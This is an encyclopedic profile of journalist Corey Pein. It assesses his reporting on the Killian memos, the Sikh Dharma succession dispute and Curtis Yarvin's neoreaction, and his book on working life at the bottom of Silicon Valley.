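# Corey Pein, Journalist and Critic of Silicon Valley

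## Who is Corey Pein, and what did he do before he wrote about Silicon Valley?

Corey Pein is an American investigative reporter who lives in Portland, Oregon. He is best known for a 2014 essay in the magazine *The Baffler* on neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy, and for his 2018 book *Live Work Work Work Die*, about the lower rungs of the technology business. Before writing either, he spent most of a decade at small newspapers and magazines. One of his first big pieces, a qualified defence of CBS News, made him a target for conservative commentators.

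### Washington State, New York and the weeklies

Pein grew up in rural Eastern Washington and went to school in Olympia, according to his *Willamette Week* staff page, *Corey Pein*, which doesn't name the school. *Digital Doomlands* (Dundas and Patail, 2018), an article in the magazine *Portland Monthly*, reports that he tinkered with code as a boy and fixed friends' computers. It gives his age as 36 in June 2018, so he was in his early twenties when his first well-known article, a cover-length piece, appeared in the January/February 2005 issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, a magazine of press criticism based at Columbia University. The byline describes him as an assistant editor at the magazine.

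Pein has worked at *Willamette Week*, in Portland, "on and off since 2006", according to its staff page, and he writes for it again today. The paper is an alternative weekly, a free local newspaper that favors investigations and opinionated writing. Such papers are funded mostly by advertising and tend to define themselves in contrast to the local daily. Nieman Lab (2014), which covers the news business from Harvard, called *Willamette Week* a Pulitzer-winning alt-weekly.

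By the summer of 2010 Pein was writing for another alternative weekly, the *Santa Fe Reporter* in New Mexico. The Portland company that publishes *Willamette Week* has owned the Santa Fe paper since 1997, according to the online encyclopedia WordDisk. In the spring of 2012 he was reporting for *Willamette Week* again. The journalism institute Poynter picked up his story about the firing of an editor at the *Oregonian*, Portland's daily.

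His published biographies do not give exact start and end dates for most of these jobs. A stint at the *Metro Spirit*, a weekly in Augusta, Georgia, is unconfirmed, with no byline or staff listing to support it. Neither the staff page nor the author biography on Salon's *Corey Pein* page lists it, but that proves little, since both also omit his job in Santa Fe, where his work is easy to find.

### "Blog-Gate"

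On September 8, 2004, less than two months before a presidential election, CBS anchor Dan Rather reported on *60 Minutes II* that George W. Bush had received preferential treatment in the Texas Air National Guard during the Vietnam War. The story relied on four memos that carried the name of Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, Bush's supervisor in the Guard, who had since died. In one, the purported author complained that Bush had made no attempt to meet his training certification or take his flight physical. A former Guardsman, Bill Burkett, had given the memos to Rather's producer, Mary Mapes. Conservative bloggers and forum users began calling the memos forgeries while the programme was still on the air. Within two weeks, Rather apologised for broadcasting a story that CBS could not confirm, and Burkett admitted lying to the network about where the memos came from.

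Pein came to the affair late and, by his own account, with little sympathy for CBS. In a July 2005 essay, Newswatch's *Electronic Graffiti Walls or Online News Sources?*, he recalled that he had assumed the memos were forgeries and suspected a set-up. His editors sent him to Texas in late October 2004 to follow a lead to the memos' source. The lead came to nothing, but as he drove around the state knocking on doors, he came to think that the press coverage of the scandal was itself the story.

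In *Blog-Gate*, Pein (2005) granted that CBS had blundered but accused its critics of the same faults. He argued that partisan bloggers had drawn firm conclusions from flawed information and that mainstream reporters had repeated them unchecked. Of the three kinds of evidence about the memos, he found the typography inconclusive and the military terminology more telling but not final. He thought the recollections of the people involved were the most promising line of inquiry, but reporters had hardly pursued it.

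The main witness in the typographic case was Joseph Newcomer, a computer scientist who had helped develop electronic typesetting. Newcomer typed the text of a memo dated August 1972 into Microsoft Word. In less than five minutes, he had a page that matched the original with virtually no errors when he held one in front of the other. He declared the memo a modern forgery and called any other position indefensible. Pein objected that Newcomer had begun by presuming forgery, and that a replica proves nothing because a person can replicate almost any document in Word.

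Pein's objection has some merit. An overlay cannot date a document without the further premise that no typewriter likely to be in a Guard office in 1972 could have produced the same page. But Pein overlooked how quickly Newcomer got his match. A patient forger can adjust a word processor document until it matches any typed sheet, but Newcomer had spent only five minutes, most of it presumably typing. A near-perfect match would be expected if the memo had been produced in Word, and a remarkable coincidence if it had been produced on a typewriter. The experiment was therefore real evidence, though it fell short of the certainty Newcomer claimed. Pein also addressed only this one step of a much longer technical analysis, remarking that its length discouraged close examination.

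His account of how the claim spread was better supported. Newcomer posted the result on September 11. The conservative blog Little Green Footballs, which had run the same experiment first, linked to it the next day as authoritative. On September 14 the *Washington Post* featured Newcomer, and three cable networks carried the *Post*'s account that night. He was a guest on Fox News the next day. David Hailey, who taught technical writing at Utah State University, was less confident than Newcomer. He concluded that the memos might have come from a typewriter, but added that this would not make them genuine. The blog Wizbang found a draft of Hailey's work online, misread it, and called him a liar and a fraud. Anonymous callers then demanded that the university dismiss him.

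Pein also showed that some typewriters of the period could print the small raised "th" that appears in the memos, which many bloggers had denied. His source was Bobby Hodges, Killian's superior, who still believed the memos were fakes because of their vocabulary. Hodges counted twenty-one mistakes in it, including "OETR" where the Guard wrote "OER", for Officer Effectiveness Report, and "billets" where it said "positions".

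Against the first of these, Pein noted that Burkett had used the correct abbreviation in a book published that March, so he presumably wouldn't have got it wrong if he had forged the memos. Against the second, he had a yellowed newspaper and Air Guard documents that use the word "billets". This was good legwork, but it is weaker evidence than he thought. The earliest usage he could vouch for dates from the mid-1980s, more than ten years after the supposed date of the memos. The point about the abbreviation clears only Burkett, and Pein left most of Hodges's list unanswered.

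The best reporting in the article concerns the witnesses. Newspapers had examined Burkett's politics closely but quoted Bush's defenders with almost no background. Joe Allbaugh, whom several papers identified only as Bush's former chief of staff, had since run the Federal Emergency Management Agency under Bush and then headed a firm that helped companies win contracts in Iraq. Maurice Udell, a retired commander whom the *Fort Worth Star-Telegram* quoted calling the memos ridiculous, had resigned from the military under orders after an Air Force investigation into contract fraud. Dean Roome, Bush's old roommate in the Guard, told Pein about a private party in Houston in the spring of 2004, where Bush had met about a dozen old friends, some of them from the Guard. Readers deserved to know these things, but none of it bears on whether the memos were real, and an honest friend of the president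 could have recognised a fake as easily as anyone else.

Pein concluded that nobody knew enough to call the memos even "apparently bogus", as the *Washington Post*'s media reporter Howard Kurtz had. The circulating versions were copies of copies, scanned and faxed from an unknown original, and document examiners conceded that no one could prove them real or fake with absolute certainty.

Jonathan V. Last, online editor of the conservative *Weekly Standard*, replied within days in *Prove It* (2005), now available from the Washington Examiner. Last mainly complained that Pein had set a burden of proof nobody could meet, then scolded everyone who reached a conclusion without meeting it. He also defended Newcomer's analysis as definitive and thought Pein was absurdly gentle with Burkett, who by then claimed he had got the memos from a mysterious woman at a livestock show.

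Last was right about the burden of proof. An examiner may well need the original paper and ink to show that a document is genuine, but a single anachronism, visible even in a photocopy, can be enough to show that it is fake. Pein treated both kinds of proof as equally unattainable. He also asked for absolute certainty before allowing the phrase "apparently bogus", which means only that something is likely fake. Burkett's changing story matters here too. Pein mentioned the lie but quickly moved on to complain that a hostile blog came first in a Google search for Burkett's name.

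Last overreached elsewhere when he wrote that Pein's case rested largely on the memos being genuine. Pein had said only that their origin was unknown. Last also called the charge of a logical error silly and referred readers to another blogger for the reasons. He did not address the material on undisclosed ties or on errors in the coverage, such as *Newsweek*'s false statement that Rather had admitted relying on false documents.

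The commission CBS appointed to investigate the broadcast reported later that January. It did not declare the memos forgeries, which was consistent with Pein's caution. But Peter Tytell, the typewriter specialist it consulted, concluded that they had been made on a computer, which is hard to reconcile with Pein's verdict that the typography was inconclusive.

Pein also had defenders. In *Brave new media, my ass*, a blog post of January 6, 2005, David Neiwert welcomed the article as proof that bloggers who called themselves the new journalists had not met the most basic standards of the old ones. He quoted the passage on Newcomer at length, endorsed it, and linked to further accounts of Hailey's treatment. The post is a weak defence because it adds no new evidence about the memos and does not address the difficulty over the standard of proof. It does support the narrower complaint that people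 with large audiences had published accusations before checking them.

Stronger evidence for that complaint came in March 2005, when the same blogs attacked a Republican memo on the political uses of Terri Schiavo, a dying woman whose case had become a national controversy. They again cited typography, formatting and diction, but this memo was real, and a congressional aide admitted writing it. Pein emphasized the episode in his Newswatch essay. It shows that the bloggers' methods could lead them to reject a genuine document, but not that the Killian memos were authentic. He argued more broadly that blogs have only as much power as other people's attention gives them, and that reporters should leave the internet to the bloggers and go outside. He later made a career of writing about people he first came across online, usually by going to observe them in person.

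### "Khalsa vs. Khalsa"

Pein's *Khalsa vs. Khalsa*, published in the *Santa Fe Reporter* around July 2010, is a more conventional and sturdier investigation. It examines Sikh Dharma, a religious group that Yogi Bhajan, a former Indian customs official, built up after moving to North America in 1968. Bhajan taught a mixture of yoga and Sikhism to thousands of mostly white, middle-class Americans, who put on turbans and took the surname Khalsa. Members founded Akal Security in New Mexico in 1980, and others ran Golden Temple, the Oregon company behind Yogi tea. *The Golden Temple Miracle* (Khalsa, 2010), published in the *Eugene Weekly* some months before Pein's article, gave a believer's view of Golden Temple. The company had begun with $600 and three used pizza ovens, and its founders saw work as inseparable from worship.

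Pein set out to explain how the succession had gone wrong after Bhajan died in 2004. A year before his death, Bhajan and his advisers had begun to set up a new corporate structure. Unto Infinity, a company near the top of it, owned Akal and part of Golden Temple. It also controlled an administrative nonprofit and, through it, Sikh Dharma International, which was in charge of religious doctrine. This allowed the business leaders to replace the religious leaders, which they did in December 2009. Staff had to sign a loyalty oath or leave. The ousted leaders, who had already gone to court in Portland that autumn, accused the business side of abandoning the faith, withholding about $50 million in property, stock and donations, and raising one executive's pay from $127,000 to $800,000. The defendants answered that they were carrying out Bhajan's wishes and could lay off anyone they wanted.

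The article matters beyond the church because so much money was at stake. Pein used a federal contracts website to establish that Akal and a subsidiary had received at least $3.5 billion in federal awards since 2000 for guarding courthouses, military bases and embassies. He reported that Akal had paid $18 million to settle a lawsuit over poorly trained guards at Fort Hood in Texas, and that it had given $46,000 over the years to the political committees of New Mexico's governor, Bill Richardson. He also revisited a 1988 case in which federal agents charged a Bhajan deputy in Virginia with trying to smuggle marijuana. The man later went to prison, though he has since called the case entrapment. When the matter resurfaced in 1999, an Akal spokesperson said the man had no relationship to the company or the religion. Pein found tax records that listed him as board president of one of Bhajan's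 foundations at the time of Bhajan's death.

Pein's reporting leans toward the plaintiffs, partly for reasons outside his control. His one long interview within the movement was with Avtar Hari Singh, the lead plaintiff, who showed him around the temple. The defendants' lawyer did not return his call, so he drew their arguments from court filings and the Eugene *Register-Guard*. The opening scene, in which a man pounds on an office door, comes from one participant's email and a legal complaint. Pein labels it as a claim each time, and he says early on that neither side could claim total purity.

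Pein acknowledged that the *Register-Guard* had covered the case closely, so WordDisk cannot be right to credit him with the first article to examine the disputes. The court case was still pending when he published, and the judge had barred the business leaders from selling Akal until it was over. That autumn the editor of The Sikh Bulletin (2010), a long-standing critic of Bhajan, wrote to the *Register-Guard* after other readers had objected to its reporter's work.

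### Demotix

Pein then left newspapers for a startup, a young company built to grow fast, usually on investors' money and before it makes a profit. Much of that money is venture capital. Venture capitalists take a share of many young companies, expecting most to disappoint and hoping that a few will grow large enough to pay for the rest. A business that only covers its costs is of little use to them, so founders face pressure to expand quickly and then sell. Years later, Pein told Dundas and Patail that venture capitalists want ideas with revenue potential, and that this usually means finding another industry to destroy.

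Demotix was a London photo agency for freelancers and amateurs. Its founder, Turi Munthe, said the idea dated from late 2007 (Morris, 2013, *Where Does Citizen Media Go From Here?*), and the service opened in 2009. Two years later it had more than 4,500 active photographers, who sent in nearly 25,000 pictures a month, many from places that established news organisations struggled to reach (Pickerell, 2011, *Corbis Images Invests in Demotix*). Corbis, a picture-licensing business owned by Bill Gates, began distributing Demotix pictures in March 2011 and made its first investment in the company that August, when it bought a stake. Because Corbis was a larger firm in the same trade, this was not venture capital in the strict sense. It took over the whole company on November 14, 2012 (Mergr, *Corbis Images Uk Acquires Demotix*). Demotix called the sale an enormous step towards becoming a competitive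 international agency (*Citizen newswire Demotix acquired by Corbis*).

Pein was editor in chief when the sale went through, according to a *New York Times* review of his book that also ran in the Star Tribune. He must have been fairly new to the job, since he was still reporting in Portland that spring. The new owner reshaped the service and cut staff. Munthe had left by April 2013, and Pein resigned in May. He explained why in a blog post that attacked Corbis by name. Parts of the post survive in duckrabbit's *‘Top 5 Reasons I Quit My Job’ by Corey Pein* (2013).

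In the post, Pein wrote that news organisations still bought pictures of combat but no longer paid enough to cover the cost of getting them, so the work fell to young freelancers and anonymous local stringers who did not realise how little the industry valued their lives. He had asked who would express condolences if a contributor died taking pictures, and whether anyone from Corbis would call the family, but he never got a response. This is only Pein's side of the dispute, and he was leaving the company. Still, its later history reflects poorly on its owners. Gates sold Corbis's picture business to a Chinese company in January 2016, and Demotix went offline. PetaPixel's *Demotix Photographers Still Waiting a Year After Corbis Sold to VCG* reported that contributors had waited more than a year for word from the new owner.

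Demotix was probably the "photojournalism database" that Dundas and Patail counted as one of Pein's two failed startups. The other was a digital news site they did not name. Through the two ventures, he had seen up close what happens to journalism when it becomes a technology business, though only from Portland and London. When Dundas and Patail asked why anyone would move to Silicon Valley after two failures, he replied that the industry prizes failure and he had not yet tried failing there.

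## What did he claim about neoreaction, and how well has it held up?

Neoreaction, or the Dark Enlightenment, opposes both democracy and equality. Curtis Yarvin, a San Francisco programmer, began it in 2007 with a blog called *Unqualified Reservations*, which he wrote under the name Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin holds that order matters more than anything else and that only one ruler with undivided power can secure it. Unlike earlier monarchists, who appealed to God, he is an atheist. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* (2025) explains that he came to monarchism through radical libertarianism. He drew partly on Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who argued that elected politicians think in the short term while kings can plan ahead.

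On his blog, Yarvin proposed running a country as a joint-stock company. Shareholders would own it, and a board could dismiss its chief executive, who would otherwise rule without restraint. The world would contain thousands of these small states, with few barriers to moving between them. He blames the present order on the "Cathedral", his name for the universities and the press. He thinks these institutions move together without anyone directing them and promote whatever ideas justify more power for officials and experts.

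The other main figure is Nick Land, a British philosopher. Barba-Kay (2025) writes in *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment* that one of the movement's recurring claims is that supposed racial differences in IQ do or should lead to differences in social rank.

### "Mouthbreathing Machiavellis"

Pein found Yarvin through a TechCrunch article and then read through his blog. His essay, *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis Dream of a Silicon Reich*, appeared in The Baffler on May 19, 2014. Much of it exposes what Yarvin had written, and that part is solid because it rests on quotation. In a 2012 talk to California programmers, Yarvin called for a "national CEO", said that the usual word for this was dictator, and drew applause. Elsewhere he called slavery "a natural human relationship". Yarvin now says he would phrase some of his old remarks on race differently, but in 2025 he also said that the sentiments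 behind his most outrageous lines were serious and still are, so Pein was right to treat them as a political program rather than a joke.

More ambitiously, Pein claimed that Yarvin's ideas were changing the politics of rich people in the technology business. The essay's best evidence of influence concerns someone with little power, Justine Tunney, a Google engineer and former Occupy Wall Street activist. In March 2014 she posted a petition on the White House website asking for a referendum to retire all government employees on full pensions, hand their authority to the tech industry and make Google's Eric Schmidt "CEO of America". Reporters treated it as a joke. Pein traced the first demand word for word to Yarvin's 2012 talk, and Tunney was telling Twitter followers to read Moldbug. The shared wording and her open acknowledgement are very good evidence that Yarvin influenced her, but she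 was only one engineer, and the petition failed.

The evidence about Balaji Srinivasan is much thinner. Srinivasan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and in a 2013 talk to would-be founders he called for an "opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology". He referred to his opponents in government, publishing and the universities as "the paper belt". Pein wrote that this mirrored the Cathedral, but noted that Srinivasan never mentioned Moldbug. The two lists of enemies overlap, but Srinivasan could easily have arrived at his independently, since American conservatives have complained about professors and journalists for generations. The Bulwark points to a regular column in the early *National Review* that mocked "The Liberal Line".

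The idea of corporate city-states, which far fewer people hold, is a closer match. Even so, Pein went too far when he wrote that Srinivasan's speech promoted authoritarianism. In the passage Pein quotes, Srinivasan says that people who like their country can keep it, and he doesn't say what kind of government the new places would have.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was an early investor in Facebook, had put money into companies run by both men, including Yarvin's networking software startup, Tlon. Yarvin later put the sum invested in Tlon at $250,000, according to *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*, a 2025 *Washington Post* article by Jamison and Dwoskin about Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive in the federal government. Pein later wrote that Thiel stood by Yarvin after the link to Moldbug became widely known. The investment proves a business relationship, but it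 can't show that Thiel shared Yarvin's politics. For a venture capital fund, $250,000 is a small investment. If backing Tlon made someone a neoreactionary, the label would also fit another early investor, Jaan Tallinn, the founding engineer of Skype.

Pein also cited the $100,000 that Thiel gave Tlon's co-founder, John Burnham, in 2011 to skip college. Burnham was planning to mine asteroids at the time, so the grant has no bearing on Yarvin. Thiel's support for the Seasteading Institute, which hopes to build floating settlements outside any government's control, is better evidence of his views because the money's sole purpose was political.

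The strongest material on Thiel is his own 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in which he wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". The essay is direct evidence that Thiel had lost faith in democracy, but it doesn't show that he got the idea from Moldbug, as Pein implied by writing that Thiel "echoed" Moldbug. Hoppe had made a libertarian case against democracy before either of them, and both could have drawn on the same tradition.

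In a 2012 lecture at Stanford, Thiel said that a startup is "basically structured as a monarchy" and that this works better for startups. Pein conceded that Thiel did not extend the point to countries, but a few lines later he called it "clear" that Thiel saw corporations as the governments of the future and capitalists like himself as the kings. None of the passages he quotes goes that far. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025) that a chief executive can rule like a king because a government stands over the company and enforces its rules. A person can therefore consistently want chief executives to have dictatorial power and countries to have constitutional government.

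Pein acknowledged part of this gap. He wrote that Thiel had "never publicly endorsed" Yarvin's blog or neoreaction in general, and claimed to detect only a "whiff" of Moldbug in Thiel's writing. He also remarked that California's libertarian programmers inhabit a small world, meaning that the connections should surprise nobody. But this also makes the connections less informative, because people in such a small circle would share investors and use similar phrases whether or not they had a common political program.

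### Thiel's answer

Later in 2014, *The Baffler* hosted a debate in New York between Thiel and the anthropologist David Graeber, and a *New York Times* reporter asked Thiel about Pein's story. Thiel called it "vaguely flattering" and "the full-on conspiracy theory". He said nobody was sitting around plotting the future, though he sometimes thought it would be better if people were. Pein quotes the exchange in his second essay on the subject, *The Moldbug Variations* (*The Baffler*, 2017).

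Pein wrote that Thiel "denied nothing", which isn't quite right. Thiel did deny that there was a plot, though Pein had not alleged one. He did not dispute the investment or the Cato essay, both of which Pein had documented. Thiel's answer was evasive, but Pein had made evasion easier by claiming more certainty than his evidence supported.

After the debate, Yarvin emailed Pein to congratulate him on the deal for the book that became *Live Work Work Work Die*. Pein had not yet signed a contract. He had mentioned the deal to some people at *The Baffler*, one of whom had told Thiel at the event, and he figured that Thiel had told Yarvin. That is a likely explanation, though Yarvin could have heard from anyone else who knew. At most, the email shows that Yarvin and Thiel were in touch. Yarvin also suggested lunch in San Francisco, but it never happened, and neither essay draws on an interview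 with him.

### "The Moldbug Variations"

On October 5, 2017, BuzzFeed News published a long investigation of the far right by Joseph Bernstein. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (2017), Bernstein relied mainly on a trove of emails from an undisclosed source. In one exchange, Yarvin told Milo Yiannopoulos, a prominent writer for the right-wing site Breitbart, that he had been "coaching Thiel" and had watched the election at Thiel's house. Yarvin described Thiel as "fully enlightened, just plays it very carefully".

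Pein's second essay appeared four days later. He called the exchange a smoking gun, with some irony, and concluded that Thiel and Yarvin were "ideological comrades" as well as business associates. He allowed for some boasting and doubted that Thiel relied on Yarvin for tactical advice.

The emails support part of this. Yarvin knew where he had watched the election and wasn't writing for the public, so he and Thiel were probably on friendly terms and talked about politics. "Fully enlightened" is weaker evidence, since it is Yarvin's description of what Thiel believes. Yarvin also had an obvious reason to exaggerate, because coaching a billionaire would make him sound more important. The claim is also hard to test, because if Thiel "plays it very carefully", his silence can be read as confirmation.

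Pein stretched the evidence further when he explained what Yarvin meant by calling Thiel "enlightened". He went through Yarvin's ugliest opinions, including the view that Nazi Germany had acted in self-defence, as though Thiel must share them all. Yarvin may have meant only that Thiel had given up on democracy, which Thiel had said in print eight years earlier.

Pein then imagined federal inspectors reviewing Thiel's "associations and political beliefs", because Thiel's company Palantir handled sensitive data for the government. Vetting contractors is normal, but an official inquiry into a citizen's beliefs fits poorly in an essay that defends democracy, even though Pein admitted it was a fantasy.

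### The forecast

Pein also predicted in the 2014 essay that neoreaction could gain power and followers with the help of rich backers, because it flattered the prejudices of the "new Silicon Valley elite". He thought the Koch brothers, industrialists who had spent heavily on libertarian causes, had proved that serious money can put people with fringe ideas into positions of authority and eventually win over large numbers of others. Yarvin's influence would therefore depend more on who his readers were than on how many he had. *The American Spectator* had been less worried, calling the movement "silly not scary".

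In February 2025, less than a month into Donald Trump's second term, the editor Geremie Barmé reprinted both essays in China Heritage's *Contra Trump*. He filed the first under "How it started" and the second under "How it metastasised", and saw a resemblance between neoreaction and the New Authoritarianism of late-1980s China. In arranging the essays this way, he assumed that Pein's forecast had come true.

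Pein's claim about positions of authority has largely held up. JD Vance and Blake Masters both worked for Thiel, the investor Pein had singled out, and Yarvin says he met them at social gatherings in those years. On a 2021 podcast, Vance, an admirer of Yarvin, mentioned him by name and then advised Trump to fire every mid-level bureaucrat and to defy the courts if they intervened. Thiel put $15 million behind each man's 2022 Senate campaign, according to The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley*, and both candidates cited Yarvin's plan to "retire all government employees", or RAGE. Masters lost, but Vance won and became vice president in 2025.

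The evidence on policy is weaker. Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, forced thousands of federal employees from their jobs in early 2025. Two unnamed people who had advised it told Jamison and Dwoskin that Yarvin was a powerful influence on those running it, and one called it an open secret that "everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin". The Bulwark repeats the quotation, so it adds no independent confirmation. beSpacific (2026) carries a later *Post* finding that nearly two dozen people hired or vetted through DOGE were still in government in July 2026, but that doesn't show what they believe.

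DOGE also differed from Yarvin's plan in concentrating on cutting costs. He had wanted to retire the civil service on full pay in order to replace the whole regime. Yarvin says he has never met Musk, and he compared DOGE to an orchestra of chimpanzees attempting Wagner. Joshua Tait, a historian of conservatism, told the *Post* that something like DOGE would probably have happened anyway, though Yarvin had spent a lot of time building a justification for it.

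Several writers think journalists overstate Yarvin's influence. The newsletter Read Max argued in January 2025 that his core ideas repackage what conservatives have wanted for forty years, such as a stronger executive and a smaller bureaucracy. It suggested that Thiel already wanted power and that Yarvin merely supplies the excuse. Its complaint that Yarvin had "no clear wins" came before DOGE's cuts, but its suggestion that Thiel's ambitions came first is a problem for Pein, who wrote that Thiel echoed Moldbug.

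Ava Kofman, in her *New Yorker* profile *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025), considers Yarvin very influential on the right but says he gets many of his ideas from conversations with powerful people. Barba-Kay calls the evidence of officials following a Yarvin program "scant and exaggerated" and thinks his online style has spread further than his doctrine. Rosenberg, in *Reactionary Bricolage* (2026), still ranks him among the American right's most influential intellectuals.

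The Bulwark gives the best explanation, which is that Yarvin provided a "permission structure", a set of reasons for investors and political staffers to support things they might otherwise have resisted. This would explain why people in government read him although nobody has tried to build the state he designed. On this account, a narrower version of Pein's forecast holds. Rich backers did get Yarvin's admirers into office, but hostility to the civil service would probably have reached government without him. Pein also feared a mass conversion, and there is little sign of one. Yarvin's two newsletters had nearly 61,000 subscribers between them in 2025, which is a lot for long political essays but very few for a popular movement.

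### Alexander's reading of the early Yarvin

Alexander reads the old blog quite differently from Pein. In Alexander's account, Yarvin warned in the late 2000s against the kind of leader he now supports. Yarvin argued that a populist who wins power through a party owes favours to his backers and has to keep lying to them and paying them off, which could end in something like Nazism. So he wanted a ruler who had never campaigned for office, a board that could remove that ruler, and a patchwork of states that people could leave. Cryptographic locks on every weapon would let the board disarm a ruler who refused to go.

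Alexander counts sixteen such conditions in a few posts and finds that the Trump administration meets none of them. He concludes that Yarvin sold out. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, he calls the movement "stillborn" because it put its hopes in competent elites just before the American right turned populist.

Pein's first essay leaves out these safeguards, and the second mentions only that shareholders might choose the dictator. The omission is serious because a reader of Pein alone could not tell what thoughtful people had seen in the blog, or that Yarvin's later support for Trump contradicts much of it. The safeguards do less to defend Yarvin, since they have never existed outside his posts and Alexander himself treats them as speculative fiction. Pein did identify the ideas that spread beyond the blog. Vance and Masters took up the mass firing of officials,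 but not the board of directors.

### Ridicule

Pein was scornful throughout, comparing Yarvin to "a fascist teenage Dungeon Master" and calling people who dream of monarchy mouthbreathers. He reasoned that Yarvin wanted to shock and that outrage would only reward him. But he also said that Yarvin "needs answering", and then hardly answered him. He tried to show that "human biodiversity", the movement's term for its racial theories, was spurious by reporting that Wikipedia had deleted its article on the subject, when he needed to answer it with genetics or psychology.

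Alexander had attempted a point-by-point rebuttal seven months earlier in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), on Slate Star Codex. By March 2014 he no longer endorsed all of it, and he accepted the complaint that he had treated every reactionary as a follower of one writer, Michael Anissimov.

Argument may also be wasted on Yarvin. Barba-Kay describes a debate at Harvard in May 2025 in which the political philosopher Danielle Allen put forward principles and Yarvin replied with anecdotes and analogies. Barba-Kay, a friend of Allen's, thought Yarvin was hopelessly outmatched, but a crowd on Reddit declared him the winner. Beauchamp usually reads opponents generously, but in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin* (2026) he concludes that Yarvin has nothing of value to say and lives off other people's charity. His scorn is more persuasive than Pein's because he shows his reasoning. For example,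 when Yarvin claims that an American election is now a war because it is a contest for power, Beauchamp points out that this is true of every election.

Pein's case is weakest where he jokes instead of giving evidence, as with the "whiff" of Moldbug in Thiel's prose. He made a stronger argument in 2022, when The Nation asked him about the Cathedral for an article by a former *Baffler* editor who had helped publish the first essay. If the universities, the press and the federal bureaucracy were so powerful, Pein asked, why were they still debating whether to charge Trump over January 6? He blamed the trouble on their weakness and the dominance of capital. Yarvin could reply that the Cathedral shapes opinion without winning every fight. But the idea that professors run the government became harder to believe in 2025, when the administration froze funding and fired staff at the main federal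 science agencies, and top researchers left.

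## What does "Live Work Work Work Die" report and argue?

Metropolitan Books published *Live Work Work Work Die: A Journey into the Savage Heart of Silicon Valley*, Pein's first book, on April 24, 2018. About two-thirds of its little over 300 pages follow his attempt to start a technology company in San Francisco, and the rest cover the industry's history and the politics of some of its richest people.

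Pein moved to the city in 2015. Climateer Investing's *High-Tech Bildungsroman* (2018), which reposts part of a review from the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, quotes his account of his plan to pitch a startup and get "obscenely rich" while writing a book about how to do it, under the working title "How to Make $30 Billion the Silicon Valley Way". The publisher's description, on Open Road Media's *Live Work Work Work Die* page, says instead that he became an entrepreneur to understand entrepreneurs. Truthdig's *Live Work Work Work Die*, a mixed review, calls the marketing misleading because Pein plainly went there to make money. But he can't have wanted the money very badly, since he was already close to a book contract in late 2014 and the company he ended up pitching was a joke at investors' expense.

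Truthdig has a more serious objection to how Pein gathered his material. He often didn't tell people he was interviewing them for a book, and he assumed everything they said was on the record. In the introduction he calls the result "not straightforward journalism, but truthful". Reporters usually defend this kind of concealment by saying it exposed wrongdoing they couldn't have exposed openly. That defense applies to a landlord who packs tenants into an overcrowded house, but much less to the tenants, who had no power and mostly nothing to hide. Pein interviewed none of the founders or chief executives of the major companies, so the burden of his method fell largely on people near the bottom.

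### Where he lived

Pein couldn't afford a lease in San Francisco, so he looked for a "hacker house", a building that rents rooms to programmers and would-be founders. Dundas and Patail printed his account of visiting one called 20Mission, which a local paper had named the city's best hacker hostel in 2014. The website showed a sunny deck and a spotless lounge. Inside, he found 41 units sharing two bathrooms and dark hallways that smelled of marijuana. City inspectors had shut the building's shared office over missing permits. Rooms cost $1,400, $1,600 or $1,800 a month depending on size, "just like McDonald's", the manager said. A dozen people were ahead of him on the waiting list, and the manager wanted tenants who would stay at least six months.

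Pein settled for an Airbnb rental he called the Hacker Condo, where he shared a room and a single key with four other people. In a *New York Times* review that Gulf News reprinted under the book's title, Nikil Saval notes that the foreign-born roommates held H-1B visas, which require the holder to stay employed. Pein's explanation for their patience, which is more persuasive than his jokes about them, is that they were badly placed to complain about a landlord or turn down extra hours.

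Pein's worst lodging was "Excelsior House", in the Excelsior District, at $1,000 a month. Salon's *"Live Work Work Work Die" paints a portrait of Silicon Valley hypocrisy* (2018) calls this the most harrowing chapter. The landlord, Luna, enforced a long list of rules and watched the residents through surveillance cameras. Two people slept on cots in the living room, a family of three shared a bedroom, and the wait for the bathroom could last hours. Someone had written "MIKE" on the only roll of toilet paper. Luna claimed to serve a niche in the Airbnb community. Pein writes that people used to call this niche affordable housing, and that it was now "Slums as a Service".

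Pein ended up in a tent in someone's backyard, also booked through Airbnb. It cost $35 a night, or $1,050 for thirty nights, slightly more than a room in Excelsior House. Brady (2018), in a short review of the book for the book-trade newsletter Shelf Awareness, notes that the tent was Pein's most pleasant place to sleep.

Pein supports his account of San Francisco's housing shortage with evidence beyond his own bad luck with rentals, which alone would prove little about the city. The New Republic's *Silicon Valley’s Rigged Game of Life* cites his figure of a 55 percent rise in formal evictions there over five years. He also met a homeless man who had a housing voucher worth up to $2,000 a month and couldn't find anywhere to use it. These facts show that the shortage was real, but not how much of it the technology companies caused. San Francisco had restricted new building for decades, so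 well-paid newcomers were bidding for a nearly fixed supply of homes, and the same boom would have done less damage if the city had built more.

### Odd jobs and Laborize

Pein tried to support himself with gig work, small paid tasks found through websites or apps. He applied to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where companies pay fractions of a penny for jobs such as labelling images. Amazon turned him down, and he could not find out why. He then advertised on Fiverr, a marketplace where every job originally cost $5. His profile, which described him as "an emergent global entrepreneur determined to change the world", got four visits and no enquiries. The lack of customers may have been due to the profile rather than to Fiverr.

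Pein spent his evenings at parties and pitching events. One party was for NerdWallet, which had raised $64 million in its first round of funding and earned fees by steering people towards loans and insurance policies. Saval repeats some of the anonymous employee reviews that Pein found online, including a complaint from staff who didn't know "what the product is". Pein also paid $29.70 to enter a pitch competition on the theme "Hack immigration".

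Justin Tyler Clark's *Down and Out in Silicon Valley*, another review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, says the types Pein met there included "clowns" in loud clothes who wanted attention, hard-working but unimaginative "drones", and "bullies" who copied the swagger of Wall Street. Tribune's *The Self-Serving Myths of Silicon Valley* (2019), a review first published in Jacobin in 2018, adds that most of the coders Pein met could do little more than paste together other people's code. Pein told Dundas and Patail that technical skill was the last thing anyone looked at and that marketing always came first.

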